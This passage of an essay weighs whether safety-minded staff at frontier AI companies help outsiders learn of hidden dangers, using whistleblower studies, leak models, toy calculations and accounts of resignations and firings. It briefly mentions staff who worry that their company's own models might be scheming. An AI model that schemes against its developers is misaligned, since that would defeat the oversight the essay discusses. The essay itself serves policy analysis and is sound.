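The Manhattan Project is one case with a handful of objectors, but there are enough corporate fraud cases to count. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, removed those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and made a few more exclusions, which left 216 cases. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Strictly speaking, these are alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing.

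In 64 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The other 152 divide as follows:

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
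| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, law firms and shareholders | 17 | 11% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. Dyck and colleagues note that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most of these cases people inside the company presumably knew, but someone else exposed the fraud.

The count may understate employees' role, because some journalists who seemed to have found a fraud alone may have had a secret tip from an employee. It also gives all the credit to whoever came first. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the Enron fraud, not Sherron Watkins, whom many people think of as the whistleblower, because the scandal was already under way when she became known. By the same rule, an AI employee who confirmed what outside researchers had found would get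 no credit, however much the confirmation helped.

Speaking out was usually bad for the employee. In 10 of the 27 employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined in detail, the whistleblowers hid their identity. In 14 of the 17 where the name was known, the person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved to five towns in ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of Time magazine and said he wouldn't blow the whistle again. But journalists who broke such stories tended to have better careers afterwards than colleagues in similar jobs.

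Alderson also received $70 million. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds in the sample, or 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Seventeen cases is a small sample, but the difference is statistically significant, and it persisted when Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. They also found no sign that rewards had encouraged baseless accusations, as weak lawsuits were rarer in healthcare.

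Legal protection without a reward did less well. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened whistleblower protection in 2002, employees' share of fraud detections fell from 18% to 13%. The later figure is only 5 of 38 cases, too few to show that protection is useless. Dyck and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that keeping your job is small compensation when colleagues shun you and promotions stop, which seems plausible. Most of the whistleblower law that covers AI companies also offers protection without a reward.

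Newer research suggests that rewards can prevent fraud as well as expose it. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes work by Lee, who looked at companies whose shares were held by state pension funds in places with their own False Claims Acts. Employees there could earn a reward for reporting financial fraud. Lee used two models that predict accounting fraud from signs such as inflated sales and overstated inventory, and found evidence of a deterrent effect. Auditors' fees also fell by about 5%, possibly because auditors saw less risk of being sued. If this is right, counting whistleblowers understates what rewards achieve, because the count leaves out the fraud they deter.

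The sample includes only detected frauds, so it can show who tends to speak first once a secret comes out, but not how often secrets stay hidden.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

A mathematical model tries to fill this gap. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need far too many people to keep quiet. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of leaks, so the probability that the secret has come out after t years is:

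L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

To estimate p, he took three secrets that employees had exposed, and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

- Edward Snowden revealed the internet surveillance programme PRISM after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) as knowing, which gives a leak rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year.
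- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, 25 years after it became unethical by Grimes's reckoning. With 6,700 people, the rate is 4.20 in a million.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI after six years. With 500 people, the rate is 245 in a million.

Grimes used the lowest rate, about one leak per year for every 245,000 people who know a secret. At that rate, 1,257 people could keep one for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure.

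At these rates, outsiders can't count on leaks to learn about secret projects at AI companies. A project known to 300 people would almost certainly come out if each had a 1% chance of talking. But at the FBI rate, the chance of exposure within a year is about 7%, and at the rate Grimes used it is about 0.1%. If only 30 people know, the chance is less than 1% even at the FBI rate.

However, these numbers aren't very reliable. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, showed that Grimes had used the wrong equation for groups whose size changes. His graphs implied that the probability of a secret having already come out could fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation, and his results for groups of constant size stood. In the same comment thread, another reader, Martin Robbins, made the more damaging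 point that three cases whose rates differ by a factor of more than 50 can't support a general value for p.

The formula has another flaw, which also affects groups of constant size. It caps the yearly rate of leaks at one, however many people know, so the chance of exposure always takes at least three years to reach 95%. In 2016, Grimes calculated that about 714,000 pharmaceutical employees could hide a cure for cancer for 3.17 years before the chance of exposure reached that level. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied nearly the same leak rate to about 887,000 drug company staff and got 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from counting in weeks instead of years. The flaw hardly matters for groups of a few hundred, but it shows how loosely the model fits reality.

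Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticizes the evidence behind Grimes's model. Grimes fitted it only to secrets that came out, because nobody can count the ones that didn't, and this makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. But he also counted everyone at an institution as knowing its secret, which makes them seem less likely to leak. Perhaps only a few hundred people at the NSA fully understood PRISM, in which case the leak rate per person who knew was about a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his estimate of the leak rate, p, is still too low for most conspiracies. He may be right, but his three cases aren't enough to show it.

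Hagen also doubts the model's assumption that a leak is enough to end a secret. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so for decades any doctor could have read about the experiment. Buxtun went to the press after his managers failed to take his worries seriously. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years. In both cases, people who could have acted had access to the information long before the scandal.

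Two further limits apply directly to AI. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so they may succeed before anyone exposes them. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else. A few executives whose AI agents do most of the work could be such a group.

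### Which of these conditions do AI companies share?

Secrets seem more likely to come out when many people know them. In ordinary AI development, hundreds of people may use a new model or see its test results before release, and they change jobs, talk to competitors and have friends in the field. In this respect, a typical unreleased model is easier to expose than most of what happened at Los Alamos, though a project run by a few dozen trusted staff is not.

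Clear wrongdoing also helps insiders who raise concerns. Fraud breaks a law that everyone accepts, and a court can put a dollar figure on it. Whitehurst could point to people convicted on bad evidence, and Buxtun to men who had gone without treatment. Franck and Szilard were objecting to a lawful policy, so their superiors could treat the objection as a difference of opinion. Much of what worries AI staff is also legal, which may help explain why insiders have revealed so few technical secrets.

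AI staff are much better off than the atomic scientists on the third condition, a recipient with the power to act. The government that Szilard petitioned was the one building the bomb, and he couldn't go to a newspaper instead. An AI employee can turn to several recipients the company doesn't control. The SEC, for example, has investigated fraud for decades and can demand documents. But few of these recipients can stop a project that breaks no law.

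AI staff who speak out have some protection but usually no reward, and those who own shares may lose money. The False Claims Act would be hard to copy because it pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and there is no money to recover when a warning prevents a disaster. A legislature could instead pay whistleblowers from fines for breaking AI safety laws, but this would again leave out dangers that are legal.

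The other big difference is how soon a warning must come to be useful. PRISM and the FBI's forensic failures stayed hidden for about six years, and Tuskegee for 25. Those disclosures were still worth making, because the surveillance was continuing, wrongly convicted people were still in prison and some of the men with syphilis were still alive. A warning about an unreleased AI model could easily be useless if it came even one year late.

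## How much does one more safety-minded employee add?

Secrets come out more easily when many people know them, so the value of joining an AI company depends partly on how many worried people already work there. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside*, from January 2025, is about a company with very few of them. The company is in a great hurry and occasionally talks about the risks of AGI, but only ten of its staff take seriously the possibility that its own models might be scheming.

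The ten safety-minded employees in Shlegeris's scenario have little political capital and have to be careful. He thinks they need to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. He still expects they could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful, because in a company run like a startup, people who want to do something can often just do it. "Ten is much better than zero," he writes, and he would like every major AI developer to have at least some such staff. He finds the scenario "scarily plausible" because the leading company might be this careless, or several companies might be about equally advanced, in which case at least some of them would very likely be this careless.

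One reader asked whether this meant that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. Shlegeris replied that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safety measures in place anyway, so one more adds much less. Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

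Others in the discussion thought he was far too optimistic about the ten. One accepted that a very well-chosen group might do something, but expected ten randomly chosen AGI safety researchers to achieve little, mainly because almost every useful change makes somebody else's job harder. A defender of the scenario conceded that at least some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy, which are unusual among AI safety people.

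This objection is fairly convincing about influence, the subject of most of the discussion. But informing outsiders takes less than gaining influence does, since a researcher with no budget or political savvy can notice a failed safety test and tell a regulator. Whether any of ten randomly chosen researchers could do this would depend mostly on luck, because they might all be on teams that never see the test.

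### A simple calculation

A simple mathematical model shows how the value of an extra person changes with the number already there. Suppose a company has n safety-minded insiders and something dangerous happens. Each of them independently has the same chance, q, of both seeing the danger and getting a warning out. The chance that at least one warning gets out is then:

1 − (1 − q)^n

An additional insider makes a difference only if they give a warning and none of the others does. They therefore add:

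q(1 − q)^n

Nobody has measured q, so the 5% used here is only illustrative. At that value, the first insider raises the chance of a warning by 5 percentage points. The eleventh adds 3.0 points, since the first ten provide a 40% chance, and the fifty-first adds only 0.4 points, since the first 50 provide a 92% chance. On these numbers, Shlegeris is right that ten insiders are much better than none, but having 60 instead of 50 adds only about 3 points.

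Growing secrecy would lower q, because fewer people would see the danger and those who did would find it harder to tell anyone. For a company with 50 safety-minded insiders, the results look like this:

| Each insider's chance of giving a warning | Chance that at least one of the 50 does | What a fifty-first adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 0.4 points |
| 2% | 64% | 0.7 points |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.4 points |
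| 0.1% | 5% | 0.1 points |

An extra safety-minded employee adds more under moderate secrecy than under light or extreme secrecy. If each person has a 5% chance of informing outsiders, at least one of the other 50 will nearly always do so without the newcomer. At 2%, all 50 fail more than a third of the time, so the newcomer has more chances to matter. At 0.1%, the others nearly always fail, but the newcomer is also very unlikely to succeed.

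An extra person adds the most when q = 1/(n + 1), the point at which the whole group, including the newcomer, would produce one warning on average. That value of q is about 9% for a company that already has ten safety-minded insiders, 2% for one with 50 and 0.5% for one with 200. A company with many worried staff would therefore have to be very secretive for one more to add the most.

As secrecy grows, the chance of any warning at all falls from 92% to 64%. The amount one more safety-minded employee adds to that chance rises from 0.4 to 0.7 points, but only because everyone else has become less useful, so the rise is not good news about secrecy.

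Real companies are probably already past the peak, so more secrecy would make an extra person less useful. If a company had 200 worried staff and each had a 5% chance of giving a warning, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be less than one in 28,000. Yet insiders at all the frontier AI companies combined are known to have revealed only about three hidden technical developments since 2024. Either the companies have had hardly any secrets worth a warning, or 5% is much too high. Even the highest of Grimes's leak rates, about 0.02% per person per year, would put the peak at around 4,000 people. But his rates are averages for whole institutions, and someone who took the job partly to keep watch should be more likely to warn outsiders than the average FBI employee.

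An extra insider can also make a warning come sooner, which matters if a late warning would be useless. Suppose each insider gives a warning at a steady rate of 1% a month. With ten insiders, the first warning comes after ten months on average, and an eleventh brings it forward by almost a month. With 50 insiders, the average wait is two months, and one more person shortens it by about a day.

### Secrets closed to all of them

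The calculation assumes that each insider's chance is independent of the others', which is least likely to be true for the projects people worry about most. A company that wanted to hide something would probably exclude everyone it knew to be worried about AI, and hiring another such person would then achieve nothing.

A rough correction is to multiply the result by the chance that the company does not close the project to all worried staff. If that chance is 50%, the eleventh insider adds 1.5 points instead of 3.0. The correction also means that if there is a 70% chance that the company will close its most dangerous project to all worried staff, even a thousand of them can't raise the chance of a warning above 30%.

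Fear can have a similar effect. The dismissals at OpenAI presumably made worried colleagues less willing to speak out, even those who had never met the three researchers. Having many insiders helps little if something silences them all at once.

A company might also stop hiring safety-minded people. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought it plausible that a company would conclude that people worried about misaligned AI constantly cause problems. Such people could then no longer join, at least not openly, and those who left would not be replaced.

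### Who would get the job otherwise?

When the company has another candidate for the job, as it usually does, hiring a safety-minded person adds only the difference between the two. Suppose ten insiders each have a 5% chance of giving a warning. Hiring an eleventh person with the same chance raises the chance of at least one warning by 3.0 percentage points compared with hiring nobody. If the runner-up is almost as concerned and has a 4% chance, choosing the first candidate instead adds only 0.6 points.

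This correction is large for safety teams, because many more people want jobs on them than the companies can hire. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Chughtai thought it pretty unclear how replaceable someone with an offer would be, since the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse. Chughtai would still much rather see the companies staffed by people who care about AI going well than by people seeking status. That is a good reason to want many safety-minded applicants, but it gives an individual applicant little reason to accept the job if the runner-up cares just as much.

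The corrections also multiply, so with both the 50% chance of a closed project and the runner-up at 4%, the eleventh insider adds about 0.3 points, a tenth of the original figure.

Replacement matters much less in jobs that worried people seldom apply for. The runner-up for a job keeping the computing clusters running may never have thought much about catastrophic risk. If that person's chance of giving a warning were 0.5%, a safety-minded hire would add 2.7 percentage points, nearly as much as with no replacement. Someone who mainly wanted to keep outsiders informed would therefore probably do better in an ordinary engineering or security job than on the safety team. Security staff are also among the few people Kokotajlo expects to know about a secret AGI project. But California's law might not protect someone in one of these jobs who reported a danger that broke no law, and many of the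 jobs help the company build more powerful models faster.

When a safety-minded researcher takes a job at Anthropic, a similar candidate who loses the place might join a company with fewer such people and be more useful there. Accepting the job could therefore do more good than the calculation suggests, though it would be optimistic to count on this.

### When outsiders want a second witness

A single anonymous employee may not convince anybody. If outsiders act only once two insiders have independently told them the same thing, a newcomer matters when exactly one of the others has already spoken. The newcomer then adds:

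nq²(1 − q)^(n − 1)

At q = 5%, the first insider now adds nothing, because there is nobody to confirm their story. The eleventh adds 1.6 points, and the twentieth and twenty-first add the most, at 1.9 points each. The fifty-first still adds 1.0 points, more than twice as much as when one witness was enough. So if outsiders are hard to convince, it makes more sense to join a company that already has many safety-minded staff.

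But secrecy also does more damage when two witnesses are needed. If each of ten insiders has a 5% chance (q) of becoming a witness, the chance of getting at least two is only 9%, compared with 40% for at least one. With 50 people inside, a fifty-first raises the chance of at least two witnesses by 0.7 points when q falls to 2%, 0.1 points at 0.5%, and almost nothing at 0.1%.

The answer is probably between one witness and two. Reuters and Mills each had at least five sources for their November stories, though journalists don't always need that many. A regulator might act on a single report if it came with documents.

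### Why ten people are not ten equal chances

Some employees see far more than others, and a company can keep all its safety staff but stop telling them things. In 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that it had felt as if Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" after the board crisis, but that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. Although he worked on governance at the company, he was largely guessing about its most important governance question. He also said that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized".

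Suppose ten insiders each have a 1% chance of giving a warning. Hiring an eleventh raises the chance that at least one of them does by 0.9 percentage points. Promoting one of the ten to a position where their chance is 20% instead raises it by 17 points, as much as hiring about 21 more people at 1%. These numbers are invented too, but differences in access within a company could easily be this large.

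Critics who expect senior people to keep the most sensitive information to themselves are right to discount new hires. But they may be too pessimistic about what those hires could learn after five years at the company, if there is that much time. Marks's remark that more senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried is encouraging, because it suggests that some of the people with the most access would recognize a danger, though they may also have the most shares to lose by speaking out.

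Openness also varies by team. According to Chughtai's comparison, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, generally didn't discuss unpublished research with outsiders or collaborate with them. Anthropic's alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team were more open. So a friend outside could learn much more from one worried researcher than from another at the same company, even if both were equally willing to talk.

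### How many worried people do the companies already have?

Nobody has a good count of safety-minded insiders, but there are two rough counts of safety staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated the number of full-time technical safety researchers at each company:

- 40 at Anthropic
- 30 at Google DeepMind
- 15 at OpenAI
- 5 at Meta

Its author made an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. Several readers thought the numbers were too low. One thought that Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years had all gone up since an earlier version of the analysis, and suggested that the current ones might also be 50% to 100% too low. The author attributed the revisions partly to a change in method, but agreed that the estimates could miss many staff who work on safety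 some of the time.

The second count, used in Olson's column of March 2026, found 373 safety staff at four companies. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, 119 of them were at Anthropic. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It counted temporary fellows, people who hunt for bugs in exchange for rewards, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none would give its own figure. Anthropic argued that safety was part of all its key teams' work.

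The spread between companies is even wider. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, but gives no source for either figure. Its figure for OpenAI is more than 13 times the 2025 estimate. Hiring can't plausibly explain most of that difference, so the two estimates must largely reflect different definitions of safety work.

The calculation should use the number of people who would recognize a danger and want outsiders to know. That group may include engineers outside the safety teams and exclude somebody who works on chatbots and mental health. The 1,300 employees who signed the July letter outnumber the safety staff Glass.ai counted by more than three to one. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned with Anthropic rather than with their own boss. Donating money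 is much easier than risking a job, so this is weak evidence that the donors would warn anyone, but it suggests that concern at OpenAI goes well beyond the safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI probably each have hundreds of worried employees.

New hiring at these companies may not add many people who could spot a danger. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the companies' job postings and found that sales and related work grew within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these are technical jobs helping customers use AI. A safety-minded employee in such a job would learn a lot about how customers use released models but probably not much about unreleased ones.

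xAI, Elon Musk's company, seems to have almost no safety staff. In February 2026, after half of its founders had left, a former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another said that many people there had grown disillusioned, partly over the lack of safety standards. Outsiders therefore learned something about conditions at xAI even though it had hardly any safety team, but they learned it from people who had already left.

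### Where would one more person count most?

The table applies the formula to these headcounts, using the higher estimates and leaving out replacement and closed projects. The counts use different definitions of safety work and omit worried staff elsewhere in each company, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

| Company | Safety staff assumed | Added if q = 5% | Added if q = 1% | Added if q = 0.1% |
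|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 | 4.3 points | 1.0 points | 0.10 points |
| Meta | 5 | 3.9 points | 1.0 points | 0.10 points |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | 0.10 points |
| Anthropic | 119 | 0.01 points | 0.3 points | 0.09 points |
| OpenAI | 200 | under 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.08 points |

If each insider has a 1% chance of giving a warning, adding one at xAI raises the chance of a warning about three times as much as adding one at Anthropic. If secrecy is so extreme that each insider has only a 0.1% chance, one more adds about a tenth of a percentage point wherever they work. The number of worried people already at a company is therefore a good reason to go elsewhere only if insiders have a reasonable chance of getting a warning out.

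Safety-minded people have been moving to Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) described as the main beneficiary when employees chose companies that took safety more seriously. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike joined it after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. But by the numbers in the table, each worried person who leaves a company with few others for Anthropic makes a warning less likely overall. They may still be happier and do better research there, which is a good reason to move.

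Safety work may be less concentrated at Anthropic than the company's reputation suggests. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the share of each company's research that is about safety, and concludes that OpenAI does much better than people give it credit for. The differences are uncertain because the companies' ranges overlap or nearly do. The post also suggests that safety researchers at Google DeepMind have more trouble getting resources.

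There are two reasons not to conclude that everyone should apply to xAI. First, the danger has to arise at the company where the insider works. The former employees complained that xAI was stuck catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a new and dangerous capability would be less likely to appear there first. Suppose there were a 10% chance that the next serious hidden danger would be at xAI and a 40% chance at Anthropic. With q at 1%, one more insider would then add roughly 0.1 points at either company.

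Second, q probably differs between companies. The Decoder quotes the view that people at xAI survive by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If that cut a newcomer's chance of giving a warning from 1% to 0.3%, xAI's advantage over Anthropic would disappear, even before accounting for where the danger arises. One more safety-minded employee could easily add less at a small company with a frightened staff than at a large one where people argue openly.

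Shlegeris's advice to stay at companies with few safety staff is therefore stronger for safety measures than for visibility. At a careless company, nobody else would put the measures in place. For visibility, Google DeepMind might be a better choice than either extreme, because it trains some of the most capable models and seems to have fewer safety staff than Anthropic or OpenAI. This staffing comparison depends heavily on a headcount of 40, though, and Google DeepMind calls its safety team "extensive".

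### The resignation that should hardly have mattered

Jacob Coxon's resignation seems to contradict the formula, which gives one more worried employee at Anthropic almost no value. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post announcing his resignation got 159 million views and moved the danger of extinction from the fringe to the centre of conversation.

Most warnings go largely unnoticed, but the formula treats them as interchangeable, so in it only the first one counts. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier had much less effect than Coxon's post, which was blunter and luckier in its timing. OpenAI had spent the preceding weekend publishing worrying posts of its own, and Newton had just written a column urging people to take them seriously.

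Coxon also benefited from the number of worried people at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks backed much of what he had written, which made it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled researcher. At a company with only two or three safety staff, perhaps nobody would have backed him. Worried colleagues can therefore make one another's warnings more effective rather than redundant, which the formula ignores.

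But Coxon's case shows only that an insider's warning can reach a large audience, in this case 159 million readers. The visibility argument also depends on employees knowing about secret projects, since they can't reveal them otherwise.

Coxon is also very unusual. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough, and most of them hadn't directly criticized the companies afterwards. The main reasons they gave were that the work was very unpleasant and that they could do better research elsewhere. Another participant in the same discussion recalled about six people who had publicly called OpenAI reckless as they left. So the value of one more worried employee may come mostly from a small chance that they will act as Coxon did, and nobody can tell when hiring who will do so.

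## What does an inside presence cost, and should worried staff leave?

Even a small chance of a useful warning would justify taking a job that did no harm. But critics of the visibility argument think these jobs do a lot of harm, because a frontier AI company's main product is more powerful AI and nearly everyone there helps with it somehow. They also expect that people who join to keep watch will end up doing what the company needs and thinking much like their colleagues.

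Joe Carlsmith discussed most of these worries in his November 2025 post announcing his move to Anthropic. He was explaining his own decision, not defending the visibility argument, so some of his answers apply to that argument better than others.

### Speeding up AI

Critics say even safety work makes AI more powerful. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. It helps control what models say, but it was also a breakthrough in making chatbots people would pay for. Similarly, a company can use a test for a dangerous ability as a target for its next model, and research on how a model works internally may suggest ways to make it more efficient.

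Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because frontier companies can do some useful things that others can't and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He is less sure of this than he would like. But he doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether to work there, since one person can do good at a company that does harm. He thinks some people he knows are doing so at companies worse than Anthropic.

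Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead one of its research infrastructure teams, and quit in 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that the company has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers who train on its models' answers, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He also gives it a lot of credit, including for delaying its next big pretraining run and moving many researchers to safety work.

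One more employee has a much smaller effect than a whole company. Suppose 1,000 people do a company's research, and a new engineer makes it go 0.1% faster. Something dangerous that was a year away would then arrive about nine hours sooner. If the runner-up for the job would have been 90% as productive, the difference is less than an hour. By comparison, in the earlier example where 50 insiders each had a 1% chance per month of giving a warning, adding one more brought the first warning forward by about a day.

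With these invented numbers, an ordinary hire increases visibility more than they speed up AI. But the speedup is nearly certain, whereas an earlier warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Someone much better than the runner-up would also do more damage, so, as one critic pointed out, the argument that you are replaceable gets weaker the better you are at your job.

The jobs differ a lot too. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) warns that some roles might be extremely harmful and advises people to be willing to leave if they come to think theirs is. This is awkward for someone who took an engineering job mainly to see what the company was building, because the harmful jobs may be the ones closest to the new models.

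### When outsiders find silence reassuring

Safetywashing means using safety work or safety staff to make a company look safer than it is. Even if its worried employees do nothing wrong, a company can point to them when officials consider stricter rules or when it wants to recruit idealistic engineers.

Carlsmith dealt with this by publishing how far he endorses Anthropic. He feels better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors', so his joining carries some endorsement. But he thinks he is much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, and that he might push harder for regulation. He doesn't intend to defend everything the company does, or to object every time he disagrees. People who read his long post will know this, but most others will learn only that another person well known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic.

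Accepting the visibility argument can make the false reassurance worse, because outsiders who expect insiders to warn them will take silence as good news. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding something dangerous, and believes that if it were, its 50 worried staff would get a warning out 92% of the time. If no warning comes, the official should lower the estimate to about 7%. But if secrecy and fear mean that the staff would succeed only 22% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

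Insiders can reduce this danger by telling outsiders how little they see and how much they would have to keep to themselves. They can probably do this without revealing secrets, though it reflects poorly on their employer and makes them seem less useful.

### Views, money and friends

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits that he used to believe what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. In his letter urging staff to leave, he recalls telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. Zarkesh describes something similar at Anthropic. He had begun to doubt the company's effect on the world, but he didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left.

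The drift that Zarkesh describes is towards thinking badly of competitors, rather than complacency about AI. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep distrusting them, as do employees who want to feel that their work is good. Someone who had absorbed this view could recognize a terrible test result and still keep it quiet because the news might help OpenAI or China, leaving outsiders as uninformed as if nobody had noticed it.

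Carlsmith hoped to protect his judgment by staying in contact with people who hold a variety of views, and he had already published his main beliefs about AI. He declined to promise that his opinions wouldn't move towards his colleagues', since he might learn something from them. This is reasonable, but learning from colleagues and drifting towards their views probably feel much the same to the person doing it. At least outsiders can compare what he writes now with what he wrote before, which they can't do for a new graduate.

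Some people stay worried for years. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, has worked on these problems for almost a decade and sincerely believes the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10%.

Money can make worried staff less willing to speak. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list their shares within a year, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Staff who owned shares therefore had an unusually strong reason not to frighten the public. Carlsmith points out that outsiders who invest in AI have a weaker version of the same problem. Giving up the money can make a warning more credible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, as saying that he no longer had "anything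 to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Each safety-minded person who joins an AI company also leaves one fewer independent critic outside. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticize the company. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place for his work on how Claude should behave. Others argue that people who want to restrain AI companies should do it from outside, since the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith replies that companies can help with restraint too, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

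The loss of critics is a particular problem for the visibility argument because insiders need someone competent to talk to. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt are among the few people who could have heard a rumour about Astra's design and explained to an official why it mattered. If both took jobs at AI companies, there would be two fewer people outside who could make sense of what insiders tell them.

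But staff can later move to jobs outside the companies. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page of advice for OpenAI staff, mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone with that background can't reveal old secrets but does know what questions to ask.

### How companies react to suspected leakers

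Employees who joined for other reasons could cause all of these harms too. Acting on the visibility argument adds another risk. If companies come to see safety-minded hires as likely leakers, they may stop hiring them or keep them away from sensitive work. People who joined to keep outsiders informed could then make the companies more secretive.

OpenAI was looking for leakers by early 2024. That January it advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyze unusual activity and promote "a secure culture", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. In April it fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information.

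Aschenbrenner disputes OpenAI's reason for firing him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he received an official warning after sending the board a memo about weak security. Months later, he shared a document about safety and security measures with some outside researchers, which he says was normal at OpenAI then. He says the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. If so, raising concerns internally had made it riskier for him to have ordinary conversations with outsiders.

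The dismissals of October 2026 raise the same problem. OpenAI had made Tomek Korbak its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt.

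OpenAI's research leaders say the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three published. In the statement, reproduced by Financial Express, they add that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety organizations. Wiblin thought the original reasons for the firings were probably a pretext, since they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. But he accepts that the later claim of a bigger breach left the real motive unclear. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what OpenAI found.

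The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, took the message to be that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even an employee who trusted OpenAI's account would have struggled to tell from it which conversations were safe.

These are five people at one company, which isn't much evidence of how the industry treats safety staff. Nobody has shown that safety staff were behind any of the known technical leaks. But a security team can restrict access on suspicion alone, and it can suspect the wrong person, as Manhattan Project security did when it suspected Joseph Rotblat of spying and missed an actual spy, Klaus Fuchs.

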